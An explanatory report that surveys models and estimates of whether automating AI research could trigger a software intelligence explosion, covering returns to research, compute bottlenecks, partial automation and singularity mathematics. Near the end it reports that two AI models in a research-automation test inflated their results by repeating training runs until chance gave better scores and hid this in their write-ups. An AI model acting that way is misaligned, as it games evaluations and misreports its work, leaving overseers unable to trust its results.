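Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical work on the existing data would add little, and proposed experiments instead. One would hold the algorithms fixed while varying the training data, to measure how much of the progress attributed to software came from better data. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they found. They also suggested testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can learn a lot from experiments that use little compute.

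These experiments would separate the effects of causes that have always changed together in the historical record. But they are expensive, because checking whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would be opinions rather than measurements, but these managers make such trade-offs regularly in their work.

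AI companies already have much of the missing information. Properly calculating the growth of research input requires knowing how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research, and how fast each part is growing. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the computing used to train models since 2024, so they cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from software.

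OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their central estimate because they did not know what share of total research spending it made up. Suppose that spending on AI coding grew 100-fold in those six months, while software efficiency and all other inputs kept tripling every year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of total inputs would then give an r of 0.93 if AI coding made up 1 per cent of research spending, and 0.73 if it made up 5 per cent. Neither figure would be reliable, because the calculation assumes that research is on a steady path and progress has already caught up with the inputs. A sudden jump in one input breaks that assumption, so the calculation would underestimate r.

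Anthropic has published more detailed figures, but they measure how far automation has gone rather than how much additional progress a given increase in research effort produces, which is what r measures. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. To produce figures of this kind, it sorted its model research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report the spending data too.

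### Would a measured r stay valid?

With better data, researchers could probably establish what r has been over the past few years, provided it was not too close to 1. Distinguishing the chess estimate of 0.83 from 1 at the usual 95 per cent level, for example, would require reducing the standard error from 0.15 to about 0.09. That would take nearly three times as many observations, or about 30 years of Stockfish records instead of 11. An AI company could gather data much faster by tracking many parts of its software at once, and an r of 0.5 or 2 would take far less time to distinguish from 1.

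A forecast, however, depends on the value of r after AI has taken over the research. In the last step of Davidson's calculation, r falls by about 30 per cent by 2030, so it would have to start at about 1.4 to still be above 1. With that decline, even a very precise measurement of 1.2 would indicate that progress will fade. But a new approach to AI could interrupt the decline in r, much as the neural network did for Stockfish. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models have already sped progress up.

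The research workforce would also change beyond anything in the data. The discovery equation has mostly described economies in which research input grows by a few per cent a year, whereas full automation could multiply it many times within months. Returns could fall abruptly, because some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. They could also rise, if highly capable AI systems make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would.

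Better data could therefore show whether r has been above or below 1 and rule out some of the more extreme values in the table, but one measurement cannot show where r will be after automation. Cunningham and colleagues recommend estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop repeatedly and extrapolating when it might cross the threshold. For r, this would mean regular measurements from inside the companies, with computing counted separately from staff.

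## Could a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

In the growth law, researchers are the only input to research. Actual research also requires computing power for experiments. If the stock of computers is fixed, a growing workforce of AI researchers might end up waiting for the same machines.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour. Total research effort, F, is then

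F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ (gamma) sets the weight of computing power, and ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, perhaps by designing the remaining ones better. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

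The table shows how many times F rises when labour grows but computing power does not, with equal weights (γ = 0.5).

| σ | ρ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no ceiling |

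When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the computing term is left, and F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) times its starting level. With γ at 0.5 and σ at 0.83, ρ is about −0.2 and the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting level. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term and F both grow without limit.

The regime changes at σ = 1, but the model's results don't change abruptly there over any realistic range. At σ = 0.99 the ceiling is about 10^30, which no research programme would reach.

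### What acceleration requires

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put F into the discovery equation in place of the number of researchers. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that hardware stays fixed. Growth in software efficiency, A, then becomes explosive under these conditions (they write φ for 1 − β):

| σ | Condition | In terms of r |
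|---|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| below 1 | β < 0 | no positive r is enough |

In the middle case with equal weights, r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden therefore halved λ, which keeps the threshold in their simulation at 1.

The last condition is far harder to meet. Once F is close to its ceiling, additional AI researchers barely matter, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β), just as it is with a fixed team of humans. The growth rate then keeps rising only if β is negative, meaning that past discoveries make further percentage gains easier. But if β were negative, a fixed human team could set off an explosion without AI, a possibility Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible". The estimates of β for chess and AI, about 0.5 and 1, support their view, and Cunningham and colleagues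 note that β is also well above zero in studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

### Two estimates on opposite sides of 1

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded to changing prices. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 1, a company that minimises its costs buys ten times as much computing power per employee, and the split of its spending between computing and staff stays the same. If σ is above 1, it buys more than that and spends a larger share on computing. If σ is below 1, it buys less and spends a larger share on staff.

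Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years they list add up to only 25. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. Each time the price of computing power halved relative to wages, the companies used about six times as much of it per employee, so computing power and labor look like strong substitutes.

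The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments it can support near the scale of the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share on computing, as one would expect if experiments and researchers are complements. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a σ of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

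The first version assumes that a test on a small model remains equally informative when the largest models grow, while the second assumes that tests have to grow in proportion. Learning from small experiments does not by itself avoid the problem. If a run at a thousandth of full size is enough, a company can run a thousand times as many, but the computing power each one needs still rises in step with the largest runs. To avoid it, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller runs.

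Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier-scale experiments | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) | 27 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) | 11 |
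| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) | 27 |
| Adjusted price of computing | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) | 27 |

The last row came from comments on an earlier version of the paper that Whitfill and Wu had posted online. Better algorithms let the same computers do more, so the effective price of computing fell faster than rental prices did. Attributing the same growth in computing to a larger fall in price lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is on the other side of the threshold. In the earlier version they leaned towards the frontier-scale estimate, whereas in the later paper they do not choose between the estimates.

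The frontier-scale estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power went into research. They assumed it was one third of training computing power for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could therefore be "badly wrong". If σ were literally zero, it would also mean that all the researchers these companies hired contributed nothing to the pace of progress, because the number of experiments never rose.

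Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. This estimate probably counts as experiments much of what the news report called training. An error in the ratio would not affect either estimate of σ if it were the same factor every year, but it could distort both if it changed over the decade.

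Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that 2026 paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues likewise call the evidence on computing "mixed". They accept that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to do so. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, yet researchers already make some successful extrapolations from very small models. Tadepalli leaves computing for experiments out of the model but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck.

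### Davidson's reply

Before that study, researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed a value from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated the σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. With equal weights, this would cap research effort at about six times its starting level. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the starting level, but Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), gives several reasons not to apply them to AI.

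These estimates of σ typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automating AI research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

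An AI company short of computing power can run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. It can also stop unpromising runs early, improve the tools around a finished model, or collect better data. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work without much extra computing power, because researchers would shift their efforts towards it.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not supply a replacement. Davidson works backwards to one from an estimate of how much faster an AI company's software could improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers joined it today. He finds any answer below 10 times implausible and has some doubts about answers below 30. With equal weights, a 30-fold ceiling on the speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, so Forethought gives −0.2 to 0 as the most likely range.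 This range for ρ therefore rests on a judgement about AI research, informed by conversations with researchers. Someone who thought the ceiling was tenfold would get a ρ of −0.3.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill calculate that computing makes up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If computing has that weight in research effort, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6.

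Davidson's strongest argument is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow with A, so F does too, and progress accelerates whenever λ is above β, whatever the value of σ. This changes the meaning of the 0.89 in the table above, because the adjustment behind it assumes that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same computing budget. If they increase the number of experiments as much as they expand the AI workforce, a σ below 1 no longer prevents an explosion.

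The argument fails, however, if experiments have to keep up with the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those runs more productive too, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the company still can't run more frontier-scale experiments than before. It could pause improvements to its largest models and use the gains for more experiments, but that would delay the smarter systems that an intelligence explosion is supposed to produce.

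Forethought's Davidson also argues from history that frontier-scale experiments are not a true bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so fewer of these experiments have been possible. If they were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but not against one of 0.83. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, research effort would still have grown 3.6-fold if the number of researchers had grown 100-fold while the number of experiments halved.

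### How large could a temporary burst be?

If σ is below 1, acceleration can't continue forever unless β is negative or experiments keep getting cheaper, but there can still be a large temporary speed-up. Suppose that full automation arrives at once and multiplies research labour by 900, as in Davidson and Houlden's definition. Suppose also that computing power for experiments stays fixed and has half the weight, and that software was doubling every three months before automation. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, which gives their median r of 1.2 once λ is halved. The results below leave out any physical limit and any fall in the price of experiments.

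| σ | Pace on the first day, relative to before | Doublings in the first year (4 before) | Pace back to its old level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.6 times | 6 | 11 months |
| 0.83 | 4.0 times | 9 | 17 months |
| 0.91 | 5.5 times | 14 | 25 months |
| 1 | 7.7 times | infinitely many, within 11 months | never |

With σ at 0.83, software efficiency improves more than 500-fold in the first year, compared with 16-fold at the old pace. That could be very disruptive, but progress does not accelerate. In the first three rows, progress is fastest on the first day and then slows. The sudden arrival of so much labour causes the burst, and the feedback loop only makes it fade more slowly. The pace would keep rising after the first day only if σ were above about 0.95.

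The pace also stays well below 30 times its old level. Davidson's ceiling assumes that doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but with λ at 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only eight times as fast. And ideas become harder to find long before effort reaches its ceiling.

Forethought suggests that compute bottlenecks probably won't block an explosion in its early stages, because a ρ of −0.2 gives much the same result as a ρ of 0 until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. But at a thousand times the labour, research effort is already three times as high with a ρ of 0 as with −0.2. The early stages may also be short. In the worked case, one path reaches infinity in the same year that the other loses most of its initial speed-up.

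Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least five orders of magnitude of progress (about 17 doublings) in less than a year on existing hardware, and puts its chance at 10 to 40 per cent after allowing for scarce computing power. In the worked case, an explosion of this size requires a σ of at least roughly 0.93, which is inside Davidson's preferred range of 0.83 to 1. The threshold on this definition is therefore about 0.93 rather than 1, and it would move with a different λ, β or initial jump in labour.

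## What if AI does only part of the research?

The threshold is at r = 1 when AI does all of the research, because a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency, A, then raises research effort by 1 per cent. People still do much of the work, and a better model helps with only some of it. If a 1 per cent gain in A raises research effort by c per cent instead, growth accelerates when r × c is above 1. Three models from 2026 show what c depends on when people and AI share the research.

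### Two conditions instead of one

In the growth law, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so unfinished tasks limit overall progress.

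The table applies the model's formula with σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would produce alone.

| AI labour, relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

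If AI can do only half of the tasks, output soon levels off at 5.9 as AI becomes more efficient, because it is limited by how fast people finish the other half. If AI supplies only as much labour as humans do, output stays at 2 even as AI becomes more capable, because spreading the same computers over more tasks adds no labour.

As A rises, AI labour grows as A^η (eta), and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−μ) (mu). The ceiling in the bottom row then rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run research output grows at the slower of the two rates, so c is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

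- efficiency returns, r × η, are above 1
- capability returns, r × μ/(1 − σ), are above 1

If A is measured in units of AI labour, η is 1 and the efficiency condition is the usual r > 1. Partial automation therefore adds a second threshold to this one.

Progress can still accelerate temporarily if one condition fails. Suppose that AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and supplies 280 times as much labour as the humans, with efficiency returns of 0.9 and capability returns of 3.45. People are still a serious bottleneck at that point, but gains in capability quickly ease it. With λ at 0.9 and β at 1, the pace of progress rises by about 70 per cent while efficiency grows 4.6-fold, and then begins to fall.

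### Where the estimates fall

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli averaged four published rates of progress. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the fall in the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a science benchmark, and split the other half among three estimates based on training. The average is a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year. Research staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the estimated returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

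Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli inferred it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in 50 per cent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Converting the horizon into a share of tasks also requires knowing how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli fitted a power law to the tasks in METR's test suite, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45.

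Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli declines to call this the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence, and because the data are noisy and describe how companies developed AI in the past.

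The refusal is sensible because small choices change the figure. If the four efficiency estimates had equal weights, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07. The efficiency condition would then hold in about 42 per cent of draws, and both conditions would hold in fewer.

Tadepalli's 95 per cent range for efficiency progress, 0.42 to 2.02, is also too narrow, because it reflects the uncertainty within each of the four estimates but not the disagreement between them. One estimate, which counts only the part of past progress that did not depend on scale, is 0.09 a year, and the simulation almost never draws a value near it.

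The power law for capability is fitted to just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Fitting it to the 27 tasks that take more than one hour gives lower capability returns, about 1.4.

### Which input matters most?

Tadepalli also calculated a Sobol index for each input, the share of an outcome's variance that would disappear on average if one knew that input exactly. The outcome here is 1 if a draw meets both conditions and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25.

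Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none meets both conditions, so no variance is left. Among the fastest fifth, 85 per cent meet both, which leaves a variance of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.13. On average across all possible rates, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance.

| Input | Sobol index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.11 |
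| Spread of work over task lengths | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 0.00 |
| All five inputs other than efficiency progress, together | 0.24 |

The 0.45 and the 0.24 add up to 0.69, and the remaining 0.31 comes from combinations of parameters. For example, how fast research staff grew changes the answer only when efficiency progress is neither very slow nor very fast.

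A Sobol index depends on the range the modeller gives each input. Widening the range for efficiency progress to cover the estimate of 0.09 would probably raise its index. Computing power for experiments has no index because the model leaves it out. The table is therefore a good guide to which of the six inputs researchers should measure first, but something else could matter more.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

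Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough now. They multiply the elasticities around the loop and compare the product with 1:

1. A 1 per cent increase in cumulative research raises software efficiency by r per cent. They take r to be 1.
2. A 1 per cent increase in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points, so a doubling adds 4.5 points.
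3. Each extra point raises research effort by some percentage, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

They therefore solved for the third number. With r at 1, the 4.5 points that come from doubling efficiency must be enough to double research effort, which takes about 15 per cent per point. (The percentages here are continuously compounded.)

They compared two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI companies are. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the product around the loop is 0.56.

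All of these inputs are weak. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| r is 2.1 instead of 1 | 9% | 7% |
| Engineers are 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 | 2–4% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% |

The highest estimate of efficiency growth that they list, tenfold a year, gives an r of 2.1, which already puts the loop above the threshold. The range of 1.4 to 2 comes from METR's survey of technical workers, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think fourfold is very likely too high. The last row matters because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If recent models have helped far more than earlier ones, the loop could have crossed the threshold without the average showing it.

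Another problem with productivity surveys is that they cover only engineers' work, which is just part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a method based on spending instead. They estimate that a one-point gain is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the gain in total effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be about half on the upper estimate and practically all on the lower one. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. By this method, the loop is probably further below the threshold than the 9 per cent figure implies.

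### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number" similar to the one for infections. It is how much a small gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, divided by how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Gains count only if they survive the whole development process, so an AI system's idea adds nothing if it fails testing or never gets into the next model.

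In the discovery equation, the increase in difficulty is β and the increase in productivity is λ × c, so the reproduction number is r × c. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the same product, and in the long run it equals the smaller of Tadepalli's two returns. The three models therefore have the same threshold. Estimates of 0.56 for the loop now and 1.07 for the long run can both be right, because c changes as AI takes over more tasks.

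Burtsev adds the generation time, which is the delay between one system and its successor. A longer delay does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast gains can build up. With a delay of half a year, a small lead in capability takes at least six months to double if the reproduction number is 2, and at least 3.6 years if it is 1.1. Progress could therefore look ordinary for years after the threshold is crossed.

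Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at important tasks, and then superintelligence. The simulation starts from the assumption, taken from expert surveys, that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration because no data determine it. In the simulation, progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit, so the reproduction number rises to a peak and then falls.

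| Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far below the threshold shortens the time to superintelligence by about two decades. Crossing the threshold makes little immediate difference. Lowering the peak from 1.06 to 0.95 delays AGI by less than a year and lengthens the interval after it by a little over two years.

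Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose that each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.25 from each of the other two. The reproduction number for the three together is 1.1. A company that measures only its own loop could therefore find a number well below 1 while the industry's number is above 1.

### What AI contributed in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures Anthropic has published of AI's contribution to its research. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When the company compared AI and human research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to code, and METR's central estimate was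 that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. These totals allow a rough check of Tadepalli's capability condition, though Tadepalli could not use the underlying categories because Anthropic did not publish them. The remaining share of the work fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, equivalent to halving every year. Tadepalli's calculation from time horizons implies a fall of 92 per cent a year. Putting the slower rate into the same formula lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.96.

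That evidence covers one company over five months, and Anthropic may not yet hand over every task that its models could do. Still, capability may not be as far above the threshold as Tadepalli's central estimate suggests. If AI can do 26 per cent of the tasks, research output in the model can't exceed about 2.2 times what people would produce alone, however cheap AI labour becomes.

Outsiders could track this share too. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current systems automate each one. The ratings are its own judgements, but repeating the exercise would show how quickly the human share is shrinking.

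Tests of individual research skills give mixed results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. It set eight open-ended research problems and had a separate coding agent carry out the experiments, so that a model's programming ability would not affect its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing power (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An AI researcher that needs fewer experiments would also ease the shortage of computing power. But the models' final scores are improving no faster than before, doubling about every 15 months.

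Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill. Anthropic tested it with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The company estimates that other human researchers would agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time.

Whole research projects are harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the original paper. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Fable achieved none. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training data did better but still fell short, so having a good idea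 and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

Both of the original models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they disclosed little or none of this in their write-ups. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check everything such a system produced. In Burtsev's terms, fewer of the gains survive the development process, which lowers the reproduction number even if the system has good ideas.

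The test covers a single invention, but other work suggests the same thing. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the conclusion in its title from two case studies, and argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop. A point on that index may therefore add less to research than a point on a test of complete projects would.

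## Does the result survive a change in the equations?

The growth law makes dA/dt proportional to a fixed power of A. In equations of that form, growth that eventually overtakes every exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord considers other equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Under most of them, growth still eventually overtakes every exponential, but it often no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

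### When A reaches infinity

Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At a given level of A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times, from the starting level A₀ all the way up, gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at t* if the integral converges, and never does if it diverges. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same condition and considers controls that would keep the integral infinite.

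In the earlier example, where β is 1 and r is 1.1, f(A) is 1.85 × A^1.1, with time in years. The integral is 1/(1.85 × 0.1), or 5.4 years, as before. If r is 1 or less, the integral is infinite.

If dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A is still finite on every date. Log A grows exponentially at a rate of exactly 1, so A grows as a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). The nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n, and because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time.

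The three curves below all start by doubling every 4.5 months. The middle one has the A log A form, with constants chosen so that its growth rate initially rises as fast as the power law's.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | A log A form | Power law, r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.35 | 7.62 | 7.72 |
| 3 | 256 | 1,650 | 3,250 |
| 5 | 10,300 | 4 million | 160 billion |
| 6 | 65,500 | 660 million | infinite since 5.4 years |

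After a year the two accelerating curves differ by about 1 per cent, which is too little for any measurement of software efficiency to separate them. Both also start with an elasticity of 1.1, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by 1.1 per cent. In the growth law this elasticity is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever r is. On the middle curve the elasticity then falls towards 1 but never reaches it.

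An elasticity above 1 over some range is therefore only limited evidence of a coming singularity. An elasticity below 1 does not rule one out, because faster growth at higher levels of A can make up for it. Ord suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing.

The A log A form has some justification. It follows if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the log of that number, because they learn a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a power law because it avoids infinity. But the gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. A × (log A)^1.01 produces a singularity, while a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find brings growth below exponential. If the A log A form were the only way to accelerate without a singularity, Ord would regard it as little more than a footnote.

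### A change of unit

Researchers usually measure chess programs in Elo points, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo points, while its odds grow exponentially, by about a third each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index is similar, because each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points.

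The choice of unit can even determine whether growth counts as accelerating. If a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on, it rises about 310-fold in a year and eventually overtakes every exponential. Its logarithm, which may be just as natural a measure, grows more slowly than any exponential.

The threshold for a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of measure. When a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can rise without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

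There is also still a threshold for r after some changes of unit, but its value may change. If researchers recorded A² instead of A, every estimate of r would double, and the threshold would rise from 1 to 2.

Some measures behave very differently from one another. Suppose a system makes ten errors per hundred hours of work, and one fewer each month. The average time between errors starts at 10 hours, then reaches 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinity after ten. But the system has only become perfect at this kind of work. METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between errors, so an infinite horizon would not imply unlimited intelligence. Software efficiency has a related weakness, because even unlimited computing might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that can't be graded automatically.

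### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation lets every gain feed back into research at once. In practice a discovery has to go into a new model, or at least a new tool, before it speeds up the next discovery. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

With a fixed generation time, no f can produce a singularity, however fast it grows, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. When f(A) is A², for example, the differential equation takes A from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If each round takes one unit of time, A instead grows doubly exponentially, from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million.

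A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a definite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up without bound

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even when every round multiplies A by 2^A. Shortening the nth round to 1/n^1.01 years produces a singularity, even when the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

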